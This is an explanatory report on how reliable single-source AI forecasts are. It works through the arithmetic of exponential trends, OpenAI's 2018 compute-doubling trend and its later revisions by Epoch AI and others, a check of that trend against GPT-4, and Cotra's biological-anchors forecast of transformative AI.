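# The reliability of AI forecasts built on a single model or data source

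## What a single-source extrapolation is and where its errors come from

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate how much computing power developers will put into their systems, what those systems will be able to do, and how widely people and firms will use them. They draw on expert surveys, prediction markets, simulations and trend lines. Governments, investors and AI companies use these forecasts to plan, although many of the best-known ones rely on a single trend, simulation or survey.

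A single-source extrapolation extends one data series, or runs one forecasting model, beyond the period the data cover. Statisticians studied the simplest version long before anyone applied it to AI. Armstrong (2001), in *Extrapolation for Time-Series and Cross-Sectional Data*, calls a forecast pure extrapolation when it uses only past values of the variable being forecast. Such a forecast assumes that the variable will keep behaving as it has so far.

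The training compute of leading AI models, meaning the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND. Anyone who multiplies today's figure by five for each year until 2030 has made a single-source extrapolation. A forecaster could do the same for capability by noting that the length of task AI models can complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, then counting the doublings left until the tasks are a month long. For adoption, suppose a survey finds that 10 per cent of firms use AI one year and 15 per cent the next. A forecaster who adds another five points predicts 20 per cent for the third year, while one who assumes growth by half each year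 predicts 22.5 per cent from the same two numbers.

### The arithmetic of an exponential trend

Most AI trends are exponential, or at least forecasters treat them so, and the usual way to state one is its doubling time, D. If the level today is y0, the level after a time t is

y(t) = y0 · 2^(t/D)

To find the time T at which the quantity reaches R times today's level, set 2^(T/D) equal to R and take logarithms to base 2:

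T = D · log2(R)

The term log2(R) is the number of doublings from the current value to the target. A thousandfold rise takes about ten doublings, since 2^10 is 1,024. The table uses invented doubling times of four and seven months.

| Target (times today's level) | Doublings, about | Wait if D = 4 months | Wait if D = 7 months | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 12 months | 21 months | 9 months |
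| 1,000 | 10 | 40 months | 70 months | 30 months |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 80 months | 140 months | 60 months |

Now suppose the growth rate is right but today's level is only half what the forecaster believed. Reaching the target then takes one more doubling, which adds four or seven months, depending on the doubling time. This delay is the same however distant the target is. The effect of an error in the growth rate, by contrast, grows with every doubling. On a logarithmic scale, a wrong starting level shifts the straight trend line up or down by a fixed amount, while a wrong growth rate changes its slope, so the forecast gets further from the truth over time. The two trends in the table differ by a factor of 8 after 28 months and by a factor of 64 after 56 months.

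A range of growth rates that looks narrow can shift a forecast by more than a year. Sarma and colleagues put annual growth in training compute at fourfold to sixfold, which means compute doubles every six months at the low end and about every 4.6 months at the high end. A thousandfold rise would therefore take anywhere from 46 to 60 months.

The reassuring result about starting levels holds only if the growth rate comes from data that the error does not affect. Suppose a forecaster has two measurements taken a year apart, and the true level rose eightfold in that time (D = 4 months). If the later measurement captures only half the true level, the rise looks fourfold and D comes out at six months. A target a thousand times today's true level then seems to be eleven doublings, or 66 months, away, when the right answer is 40 months. This effect is smaller when the growth rate is estimated from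 a longer series of measurements.

### Five sources of error

The first source of error is measurement, since the figures may be wrong. Armstrong retells an example by Alonso in which the forecaster knows the current population to within one per cent and knows the process of change perfectly, yet the forecast of population change two periods ahead has an interval of plus or minus 37 per cent. Populations change slowly, so one per cent of the level is a large share of the change. In a series that doubles every few months, the same error would have little effect. AI data have other problems. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that organisations with a stake in the technology's success produce much of the field's data. Test scores can also rise because the test questions have leaked into the training data, which Sarma and colleagues describe as a pervasive problem.

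A series can be unrepresentative even when every figure in it is accurate, so the selection of cases is a separate source of error. Armstrong gives the example of American petrol prices. From 1962 to 1981, prices unadjusted for inflation rise, and so does any extrapolation from them. If the series instead starts in 1946 and is adjusted for inflation, most of the rise disappears, apart from a jump in the last three years that Armstrong attributes to collusion among oil producers. An AI forecaster makes the same kind of choice when deciding which AI models count as leading ones, which tasks go into a test, and in which year the trend line starts. The standard advice is to use all the relevant data, though the evidence for it is mixed. Smith and Sincich found that forecasts of the American population improved with up to ten years of data. Beyond that, more data helped only slightly, except in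 fast-growing states. Schnaars found no significant gain from longer series in forecasts of consumer product sales.

A parameter is a number in the forecasting model, such as the growth rate, that someone has to estimate or assume. When there are few data points, chance scatter tilts the fitted trend line. Chatfield (1998) explains in *Prediction Intervals* that this error shrinks as the sample grows but could matter with fewer than about 50 observations, especially for models with many parameters and forecasts far ahead. A trend fitted to a dozen or two AI models has far fewer. Some parameters are hardly based on data at all. One well-known family of AI forecasts depends on the computing capacity of the human brain, estimates of which span orders of magnitude. Sarma and colleagues report that modest changes in the biological inputs to these forecasts can move the forecast date by decades.

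Structural assumptions concern the form of the model, and no choice of parameters can correct a wrong one. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, nearly doubled from about 44 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 to 86 per cent for its successor GPT-4 in 2023. An exponential curve through those two points gives about 170 per cent for 2026, which is impossible, so everyone would switch to an S-shaped curve that levels off. With a quantity that has no obvious ceiling, such as compute or revenue, an exponential and the early part of an S-curve can fit the past equally well and diverge only later. Chatfield expects uncertainty about structure to do more damage than uncertainty about parameters.

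Finally, the world can change after the forecaster has fitted the line. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the discipline's theory and practice, cites work by Clements and Hendry that attributes systematic forecast failure to a mismeasured starting point and to sudden, unanticipated shifts in the level of the series. The review gives financial crises and pandemics as examples of such shifts. For AI, Sarma and colleagues mention tighter credit, regulation, and the exhaustion of high-quality human-written text, which one set of estimates places between 2026 and 2032. Later changes can also make a forecast more accurate. Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady pace, held partly because the semiconductor industry adopted it as a planning baseline and firms worked to stay on the curve.

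These sources of error are hard to tell apart in practice. In a 1957 paper on data from 1909 to 1949, the economist Robert Solow noticed that the last seven years ran parallel to the rest but above them, and he spent about half a page on a hypothesis about this "structural shift". According to Armstrong, Hogan showed a year later that arithmetic mistakes had produced the shift.

### What a confidence interval covers

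Forecasters often publish a trend with a range around it, such as a 95 per cent confidence interval on the doubling time, which is easily mistaken for the whole of the uncertainty. Chatfield distinguishes confidence intervals, which concern a fixed but unknown parameter such as D, from prediction intervals, which concern a future value. A prediction interval ought to allow for everything that could push that value off the forecast, but it seldom does. According to freerangestats.info's *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016), the standard prediction intervals for time series typically include only the random scatter of individual observations and leave out even the error in the estimated parameters.

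A confidence interval on a doubling time covers parameter error. If the analyst computes it by resampling the cases, it also covers some of the chance variation in which cases were available, but not bias in how they were selected. It does not cover biased measurements, a wrong curve or later events. The same limit applies when analysts divide a forecast's variance among its inputs, because they can only divide the variance that the model includes.

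*Prediction intervals too narrow* (R-bloggers, 2014) describes how the statistician Rob Hyndman tested intervals from exponential smoothing, a common family of forecasting methods that give recent data more weight, against later observations held back from the fit. Intervals that should have contained 95 per cent of outcomes contained only 71 to 87 per cent. There is no obvious reason to expect better from forecasts of AI trends, which mostly have short histories.

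### Why forecasts change

A revision is a published change to an earlier estimate or forecast of the same quantity, and its cause matters more than its size. Tracking revisions requires the vintages, meaning the series or forecast as it stood on each publication date.

When a forecast is revised, people usually assume the cause is new data. For instance, later versions of the brain-based forecasts moved to earlier dates after compute and the efficiency of training methods had grown faster than originally assumed. Such a revision is evidence about AI, whereas a corrected mistake is evidence about how well the forecaster checks the work, since the earlier figure was already wrong when it was published. Hogan's correction of Solow is an example of a corrected mistake.

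A new definition changes the quantity being measured, so the old and new figures are not comparable. Armstrong gives the example of American poverty, which rises if analysts measure income and falls if they measure consumption. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, which Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A forecaster who switched from one target to the other between editions would move the date by 69 years with no new evidence.

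The last cause of revision is changed judgement, where the forecaster weighs the same data differently under the same definition, for example by deciding that recent years deserve more weight. Outsiders find this the hardest to check because there is no new dataset or erratum to look up. Many revisions combine several causes. The 2047 median was 13 years earlier than the median from a similar survey in 2022. AI systems had improved in the meantime and the respondents had presumably also reconsidered, but the size of each effect can't be determined from the two medians alone.

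### Why people still use one source, and who checks the result

Despite these sources of error, single-source extrapolation has advantages. Anyone with the series and the two formulas above can redo the forecast and see exactly what it assumes, which they can't do with an expert's hunch or a simulation with dozens of inputs. It also takes few resources. In *Forecasting by Extrapolation*, Armstrong (1984) reviewed 25 years of research, found that elaborate extrapolation techniques improved accuracy only negligibly, and recommended using simple methods and combining forecasts. Sometimes there is also no second source to use, because only one group measures the quantity.

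Armstrong's later chapter recommends pure extrapolation when the situation is stable and people know little about it, need many forecasts, and have reason to suspect the experts of bias. AI arguably meets the conditions about ignorance and bias, but its stability is doubtful. Even so, Sarma and colleagues judge that trend extrapolation has done reasonably well in neighbouring fields. They rate the robustness of compute trends as high and that of predictions of specific dates as low, though these ratings concern a signal's consistency and independence, not its accuracy.

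According to the review, AI forecasting mainly lacks outside checking. (Language models drafted most of the review's text, and its human authors reviewed it and verified the citations.) In weather forecasting and macroeconomics, competing groups have refined rival models over decades. An influential AI forecasting model typically comes from a single team or even a single person, and independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, look for coding errors or test other assumptions. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence, which the review defines as systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level, also can't be scored yet, because none had resolved when the review was written.

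Shorter-term forecasts can already be checked, and some have been too high and others too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares predictions with results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding ability. The best score was 72 per cent when the forecasters began. Their median forecast was a 16-point rise to 88, but the score rose 9 points to 81. A few years earlier, AI experts and practised forecasters both greatly underestimated progress on the mathematics test MATH. Neither result is easy to apply to a forecast for 2040, because errors tend to grow the further ahead a forecast looks, and skill on short-term, well-specified questions may not carry over to long-term, vague ones.

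Sarma and colleagues draw some confidence from the fact that expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates. They treat this shift as a stronger signal because the methods are independent. But they also observe that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them into the same errors, so the methods may not be independent.

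## The 2018 trend in training compute: a doubling every 3.4 months

In May 2018, OpenAI's *AI and compute* reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Other forecasters used this trend line for years afterward. The chart began with AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012. Its highest point was AlphaGo Zero, an October 2017 program from Google's DeepMind that learned Go by playing against itself.

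### How OpenAI built the trend

OpenAI chose fifteen systems for its chart. Each had to be relatively well known, to have used a lot of compute for its time, and to have enough published information to estimate that compute. OpenAI set no numerical threshold for "well known" or "a lot", so another team applying the same conditions could have chosen different systems.

The chart's unit is the petaflop/s-day, the work a machine does in one day at 10^15 operations per second, or roughly 10^20 operations. Where a paper described its network in enough detail, OpenAI counted the additions and multiplications for one training example and scaled up to the whole run. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed and the training time, usually assuming that the chips ran at a third of their peak. OpenAI could use both methods for AlexNet. Counting operations gave 0.0054 petaflop/s-days,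 and the developers' reported training time of five to six days on two graphics processors (GPUs) gave 0.0058.

Some of the other estimates needed more guesswork. OpenAI estimated that Google's production translation system had used between 10 and 100 times the compute of the experiment it had details for, so it multiplied the experiment's compute by the geometric mean, about 32. It aimed to be right within a factor of two or three. A factor of three is only 1.6 doublings, and the chart covered about 18. AlphaGo Zero's 1,860 petaflop/s-days are about 320,000 times AlexNet's figure, which over a little more than five years means one doubling every 3.4 months. OpenAI took its rate from a line fitted through all the points, but these two end points alone give nearly the same rate.

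AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes OpenAI's original text, which gave a doubling time of 3.5 months. The text compared this with Moore's Law at one doubling every 18 months, which would have produced a 12-fold rise. OpenAI later changed these figures to 3.4 months, two years and a 7-fold rise. The original caption already gave 3.43 months for the fitted line, so the change from 3.5 to 3.4 looks like rounding. Over five years, however, compute grows about 145,000-fold with a doubling time of 3.5 months and about 205,000-fold with 3.4 months.

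OpenAI wrote that no one could tell from past trends how long this one would last, and that it would be a mistake to be confident it would end soon. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, went further and gave a forecast that could be checked. He told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the company expected the trend to continue for another five years on proven hardware.

### When would the money run out?

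The growth came mainly from developers paying to use more chips at once, and OpenAI expected cost to end it eventually. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) estimated when that would happen. Compute was rising tenfold about once a year, while the price of a unit of compute was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. On Carey's figures, the cost of the largest experiment would therefore rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. AlphaGo Zero had probably cost about $10 million. From there, a technology company able to spend $20 billion on one experiment would reach its limit after roughly 3.5 to 4.5 years, and a US government willing to spend 1 per cent of GDP, as it once had on the Manhattan Project, would do so after five or six. Hardware that cut prices by a further factor of 1,000 would add three or four years, giving Carey's outer limit of ten years.

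Carey makes a small error in the calculation, treating 0.97, the number of years each tenfold rise takes, as the number of tenfold rises in a year. With this corrected, the cost rises tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years and the government runs out of money after 4.5 to 5.5 years. The conclusion still holds because the trend is so steep that even a tenfold error in the $10 million figure would shift the date by little more than a year. Carey called Brockman's five-year forecast bold because private companies would have dropped out before the five years were up.

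Lohn and Musser (2022) repeated the exercise in *AI and Compute*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. They priced compute on Google's AI chips at about $450 per petaflop/s-day. At the end of 2021, a model on the trend line would have needed just over a million petaflop/s-days of training compute, at a cost of more than $450 million. By May 2023 a single training run would have cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion). By October 2024 it would have cost more than about $450 billion, the same share of today's GDP as the Apollo programme took in a year.

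The obvious reply is that computing gets cheaper, so Lohn and Musser tried three assumptions about its price. If the price stayed constant, the largest model would cost more than the entire US GDP in June 2026. If the compute a dollar buys doubled every four years, that moment would move to November 2026. With a doubling every two years, faster than they thought the past decade's record supported, it would move to May 2027. A short calculation explains why the dates are so close together. When compute doubles every D months and compute per dollar doubles every P months, the cost doubles every C months, where

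1/C = 1/D − 1/P

If compute doubles every 3.4 months and prices halve every 24 months, the cost of training doubles about every 4.0 months. If prices take 48 months to halve, the cost doubles about every 3.7 months. Roughly 16 doublings separated the $450 million model from US GDP, so falling prices at either rate would delay reaching that level by less than a year. To sustain the trend, prices would have had to fall about as fast as compute was growing, and Lohn and Musser found that the price of cloud GPUs had barely changed since 2017.

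They also checked the supply of chips. If about 35 million AI accelerators reached data centres each year, which they considered an overestimate, training one model on the trend line by the end of 2025 would take every accelerator in every data centre for three years. If the supply were ten times larger, the trend would reach this point only a year later. They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years and might have broken already.

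### Whether the trend had already ended

Lohn and Musser also wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. A year earlier, Lyzhov (2021) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a forum post, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*. Lyzhov added recent large systems to OpenAI's chart and found that training compute had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021. It had doubled about ten times in the previous three years, and the trend implied about ten more doublings. Returning to the trend would have required a model with roughly 100 times the compute of GPT-3, at a cost of between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion.

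Both sides were looking at GPT-3, which took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days to train. That was around twice as much as AlphaGo Zero had taken two and a half years earlier, so comparing one record with the next shows a near standstill. Lohn and Musser compared GPT-3 with the fitted line, which stood at 20,000 petaflop/s-days on the day GPT-3 was released. GPT-3 fell short of the line by a factor of five or six, or about eight months, a gap that is easy to miss on a chart spanning many orders of magnitude. The two readings differ so much because AlphaGo Zero lay far above the line. Traced back from 20,000, the line as Lohn and Musser drew it passes through only about 34 petaflop/s-days in October 2017, and AlphaGo Zero took 55 times that amount.

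Lyzhov's readers raised a different problem, which was that estimates of a single system's training compute could vary widely. An earlier calculation had put AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, at 2.4 × 10^24 operations, which would have kept the trend roughly on track. Lyzhov's figure was 2 × 10^23, and a commenter who spotted a confusion between chips and circuit boards brought it down to 6 × 10^22. The highest estimate was 40 times the lowest. DeepMind's first announcement could be read as 600 agents each training for 14 days, whereas Lyzhov took 12 agents training for 44 days from the later journal article. Because a series of records has so few points, one ambiguous sentence in a company blog post could determine whether the trend appeared to continue.

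### More systems and a slower trend

Researchers updated the analysis in 2021 using 57 systems dating back to 1957. They found that training compute doubled every 6.2 months from 2012 to mid-2021, nearly twice OpenAI's doubling time. They thought the difference was probably due to both different rules for including systems and a real slowdown, but they did not try to separate the two.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, expanded the dataset to 123 systems and proposed an explanation. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, close to Moore's Law. From 2010 onwards, it doubled every 5.7 months for most systems. A separate group of very large models, beginning with DeepMind's first AlphaGo in late 2015, used about 100 times as much compute, with a doubling time of 9.9 months. If there really were two groups, both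 earlier results make sense. OpenAI fitted a single line that started among ordinary systems and ended among very large ones, so it treated the jump between them as growth and overestimated the rate. Lyzhov compared only very large models and found very little growth.

The explanation depends on a judgement about which models belong in the large group. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that they made this choice intuitively and only afterwards found a statistical threshold that reproduced it. The large-scale trend also rests on just 16 models, with an interval of 7.7 to 17.1 months for the doubling time. In another table, they count 19 large models over almost the same period, and the doubling time is 10.7 months, with an upper limit of 25.6 months. They say that other interpretations are possible.

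Their broader trend held up much better. In 2024 Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains this dataset, repeated the analysis with 333 compute estimates, up from 98 in the 2022 paper. It found that the compute of notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, compared with 4.4-fold in the 2022 paper. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gave 4.4-fold again in September 2025. All three versions therefore show a doubling roughly every six months, despite the large increase in the number of cases. Someone who extrapolated this trend in 2022 would have forecast well, even though it also came from a single source.

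### What counts as a frontier model

Many notable models are far smaller than the largest, because a thousand citations or a record on a recognised test is enough to qualify. Forecasters usually care about the frontier, where the growth rate depends on who is included. The table gives several of Epoch AI's 2024 estimates, all from the same database, with the doubling times and five-year growth they imply.

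| Models included | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 5.9 months | 1,200x |
| Large models, by the 2022 definition | 2010 to May 2024 | 3.7x | 6.4 months | 700x |
| Ten largest at time of release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 5.0 months | 4,200x |
| Ten largest, recent years, without two AlphaGo versions | about 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x | 5.8 months | 1,300x |
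| Ten largest, recent years, with them | about 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3x | 7.0 months | 390x |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x | 3.7 months | 77,000x |
| Ten largest language models, recent years | about mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 5.2 months | 3,100x |

The 2022 definition counted a model as large if its compute was far enough above the average for models released around the same time. Epoch AI replaced this with a simpler rule that counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest to date when it was released. On identical data, the new rule raised estimated annual growth from 3.7-fold to 5.3-fold, a difference that compounds to a factor of six over five years. The choice of ten makes little difference, since any cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20 gives annual growth between 5.15-fold and 5.44-fold.

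When Epoch AI included AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero in its data, growth looked faster before their release and slower afterwards. It preferred to exclude them because most of their compute had gone into simulating games, which makes them unlike most modern AI. That seems reasonable for a forecast of language models. But AlphaGo Zero used the most compute of any system on the 2018 chart, so excluding it removes much of what made the original trend striking.

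The row for notable language models shows a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's rate from 2018. Epoch AI attributes this fast growth to language models catching up with the frontier. They began small, grew quickly as they became popular, and slowed once they reached the frontier around 2020. Something similar may have happened earlier to the whole field. According to OpenAI, most results from 2012 to 2014 used between one and eight GPUs, so developers had plenty of room to add more. Epoch AI says one plausible reason growth at the frontier slowed around 2018 is that further increases began to require large dedicated clusters, though it isn't confident in this explanation. If it is right, OpenAI's rate was correct for the period it measured, but growth could not have continued at that rate.

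An early essay published by AI Impacts had made a related point, that OpenAI's data describe only the best-funded projects. This can be a defect for some questions, but those projects are the right cases for someone asking what the richest team can do.

### Checking the forecast against GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about three months before Brockman's five years were up. Epoch AI, which is not part of OpenAI, estimates that training it took about 2 × 10^25 operations. Most of the forecast errors below are so large that it would not matter if this estimate were off by a factor of two or three.

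AlphaGo Zero used 1,860 petaflop/s-days of training compute, or about 1.6 × 10^23 operations, and appeared five years and five months before GPT-4. If compute doubles every 3.4 months, it grows about 11.5-fold a year, or roughly 560,000-fold over that period. This gives a forecast of 9 × 10^28 operations for March 2023, which is 4,500 times the estimate for GPT-4. The table repeats the calculation for fourfold and fivefold annual growth, starting from the fitted line as well as from AlphaGo Zero.

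| Starting level in October 2017 | Growth per year | Forecast for March 2023 (operations) | Ratio to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 1.6 × 10^23 | 11.5x | 9 × 10^28 | 4,500 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 5x | 1 × 10^27 | 50 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 4x | 3 × 10^26 | 15 |
| Fitted line, about 3 × 10^21 | 11.5x | 1.6 × 10^27 | 80 |
| Fitted line | 5x | 1.8 × 10^25 | 0.9 |
| Fitted line | 4x | 5 × 10^24 | 0.3 |

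A better growth rate removes most of the error, but a forecast that starts from AlphaGo Zero is still 15 to 50 times too high. Compute grew only about 2.4-fold a year from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-4. The starting point accounts for a factor of 55 in the original error, and the growth rate for a further factor of about 80. The forecast that starts from the fitted line and assumes fivefold annual growth comes very close, but partly by luck, because the level of the line is a rough reading and nobody in 2018 had a reason to choose fivefold growth.

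Epoch AI ran a similar check from a more typical starting point, GPT-3, at 3 × 10^23 operations in May 2020. Growth of four- to fivefold a year from there gives between 1 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 operations by March 2023, a range that includes GPT-4. The test isn't independent, because the growth rates came from data that included GPT-4. Using only models released before GPT-3, Epoch AI would have estimated growth of 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models. Those rates give a range of about 8 × 10^24 to 7 × 10^25 operations, which also includes GPT-4, but its top is more than eight times its bottom.

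Lohn and Musser had come within a factor of two of Epoch AI's estimate using a different method, though they weren't predicting what OpenAI would build. To illustrate future costs, they imagined a GPT-4 with 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3. Using a formula that relates model size to compute, they calculated that training it would take at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days, or about 4 × 10^25 operations.

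### Training compute since GPT-4

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the current trend in training compute at fivefold growth a year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. The trend covers language models that ranked among the five largest. Epoch AI has also published a 90 per cent interval of fourfold to sixfold a year.

The largest models are no longer reliably the best ones. Each generation of OpenAI's GPT models had used around 100 times the training compute of the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that to continue the pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations of pre-training, the initial phase of learning from vast amounts of data. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and it probably used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less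 training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI had focused instead on post-training, the later phase that improves skills such as reasoning. New post-training methods let a developer get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training, but OpenAI had neither the time nor the spare compute to apply them at the scale of GPT-4.5.

Like GPT-5, most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 fell well short of the compute trend. They used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, whereas fivefold annual growth, the rate for the largest models, would have produced a 56-fold rise. A forecaster who used the trend to estimate the best available model's training compute would have overestimated it by a factor of nearly 20, even though the trend still held for the largest models. Epoch AI expected the best models' compute to return to faster growth,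 and thought that GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5.

Nobody outside OpenAI can easily check that prediction. OpenAI's third condition for including a system in 2018 was that enough information was available for an estimate, and developers of closed models now publish much less. In mid-2026 Epoch AI's summary still listed Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. If compute were growing fivefold a year, somebody should have beaten that record several times over within the year, and somebody may have. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post, puts a 2026 model at 1.3 × 10^27 operations and suggests that it is "probably Mythos 5", from the AI company Anthropic, but this is one writer's guess and does not come from Anthropic or Epoch AI. If developers don't disclose their largest runs, the measured trend will flatten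 even if actual growth has not slowed.

Deciding what to count has also become harder. A developer may use a large model to write training material for a smaller one, and it is unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger. Epoch AI's figures for GPT-5 cover only the final training run, which took less compute than GPT-4.5's, but GPT-5 probably took more if the experiments leading up to that run are included.

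Chip sales are easier to track from outside than training compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* from September to November 2026 include several on chips, but none estimates the training compute of a 2026 model. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, half the rate of the largest training runs. If both rates continued, the share of new chips needed for the largest run would double each year. Longer runs have reduced this need so far, since Epoch AI found that training times for frontier language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year. It also calculates that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, and on current trends they would reach that limit around 2027. Developers would then have to buy or connect chips faster, or let training compute grow more slowly.

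## The biological-anchors model and the assumed rate of algorithmic progress

To predict the date of a capability from the growth of training compute, a forecaster also has to estimate how much compute the capability takes and how quickly better methods reduce that amount. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate both in a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). In an interview for AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra defines transformative AI (TAI) as AI that makes the economy grow about ten times faster. Her median date for it was around 2050.

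Older forecasts also compared computers with brains. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Moravec estimated when computers would match the number of operations a brain performs each second, whereas Cotra estimated the compute needed to train such a system, a far larger number.

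### From the brain to a date

Cotra started with the training compute that transformative AI would need if developers had only the methods of 2020. Nobody knew this figure, so she built a probability distribution from several biological quantities, her "anchors". The central ones assume a neural network somewhat larger than the human brain and work out the cost of training it:

training compute = operations per subjective second × horizon length × number of data points

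A subjective second is roughly the amount of experience a person takes in in one second. The horizon length is how long the network must act before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. It is about a second for predicting the next word, but could be months for running a research project.

The estimated training compute depends heavily on the horizon. Suppose the network performs 10^16 operations per subjective second and needs 22 trillion data points, which a commenter on Cotra's later work gives as the report's median. With a horizon of one second, training takes about 2 × 10^29 operations, nearly six orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more than GPT-3. A horizon of 1,000 seconds raises the gap to about nine orders of magnitude, and a horizon of a year raises it to more than thirteen.

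Other anchors don't involve a neural network. The lowest is the computation a human brain performs while growing up. The same discussion includes an estimate of 10^23 operations for a 30-year-old's brain, less than had already been used to train GPT-3. The highest is the computation performed by all animal brains over evolutionary history, which Cotra calculated by counting nematodes and treating the contribution of other animals as negligible. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that she divided 90 per cent of the probability among the anchors and kept 10 per cent for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

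The second half of the model estimates when a developer could afford the training. Cotra extended trends in how much a developer would spend on one training run, how many operations a dollar buys, and algorithmic progress, meaning the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. She estimated that a dollar bought about 10^17 operations in 2020, so a billion dollars bought about 10^26. She assumed that the number of operations per dollar would double every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the compute required every 2.5 years. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is roughly the share of the distribution of compute requirements that a developer could afford by that year.

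*Biological Anchors* (2022), a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives Cotra's results as a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. Cotra also published conservative and aggressive versions, which *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* compares. The chance of transformative AI by 2036 was 2 per cent in the conservative version, 18 per cent in her best guess and 45 per cent in the aggressive version. The conservative version's median was 2090, forty years later than the best guess.

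### The assumption about algorithms

The 2.5-year halving time came mainly from one paper. Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet's performance. The newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute required halved about every 16 months.

Cotra deliberately chose a slower rate than the one measured in image recognition. Large groups of researchers had worked directly on image recognition, with a clear score to improve, whereas nobody could work directly on reducing the computation needed to train a transformative model, because no such model existed. Progress might also require separate advances in vision, language and motor control. She expected many readers to want a different figure, and wrote that, of her model's four main components, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic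 progress".

Her argument was reasonable, but one could also have argued the opposite. AlexNet's performance was an old and fairly easy target by 2019. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, cites research in which the apparent speed of progress varies by an order of magnitude with the difficulty of the task. Researchers have already found most of the savings on easy tasks but still have plenty left to find on hard ones.

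### How much this one rate changes the forecast

Suppose transformative AI needs 10^10 times the compute of today's largest training run. If physical compute grows by a factor g each year and algorithms cut the requirement by a factor a, the gap closes after T years, where

T = 10 / (log10(g) + log10(a))

The table keeps physical compute growing at fourfold a year, close to the actual trend, and changes only the algorithmic rate.

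| Algorithmic progress | Factor per year | Years to close the gap | Growth in physical compute by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement halves every 2.5 years | 1.3x | 13.8 | 210 million-fold |
| Requirement halves every 16 months | 1.7x | 12.1 | 19 million-fold |
| Threefold a year | 3x | 9.3 | 380,000-fold |
| Sixfold a year | 6x | 7.2 | 23,000-fold |

Raising the assumed rate of algorithmic progress from Cotra's figure to threefold a year shortens the forecast by four and a half years. Doubling that rate to sixfold shortens it by only two more, because the number of years depends on the logarithm of the rate and growth in physical compute already accounts for much of the overall progress.

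The last column shows why the table probably understates the effect. Slow algorithmic progress requires physical compute to keep quadrupling for almost 14 years, which is hard to pay for. Suppose instead that compute quadruples for ten years and then stops growing. At threefold or sixfold algorithmic progress, the gap closes before growth stops. At Cotra's rate, the first ten years close 7.2 of the ten orders of magnitude, and algorithmic progress alone takes another 23 years to close the rest, for a total of 33 years instead of 14. A complete stop is an extreme assumption, but any slowdown in spending would also increase the effect.

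### The 2022 revision

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median to 2040, with a 35 per cent chance by 2036 and 60 per cent by 2050. These were her overall personal probabilities, not results from a new run of the model, although the two had been close in 2020.

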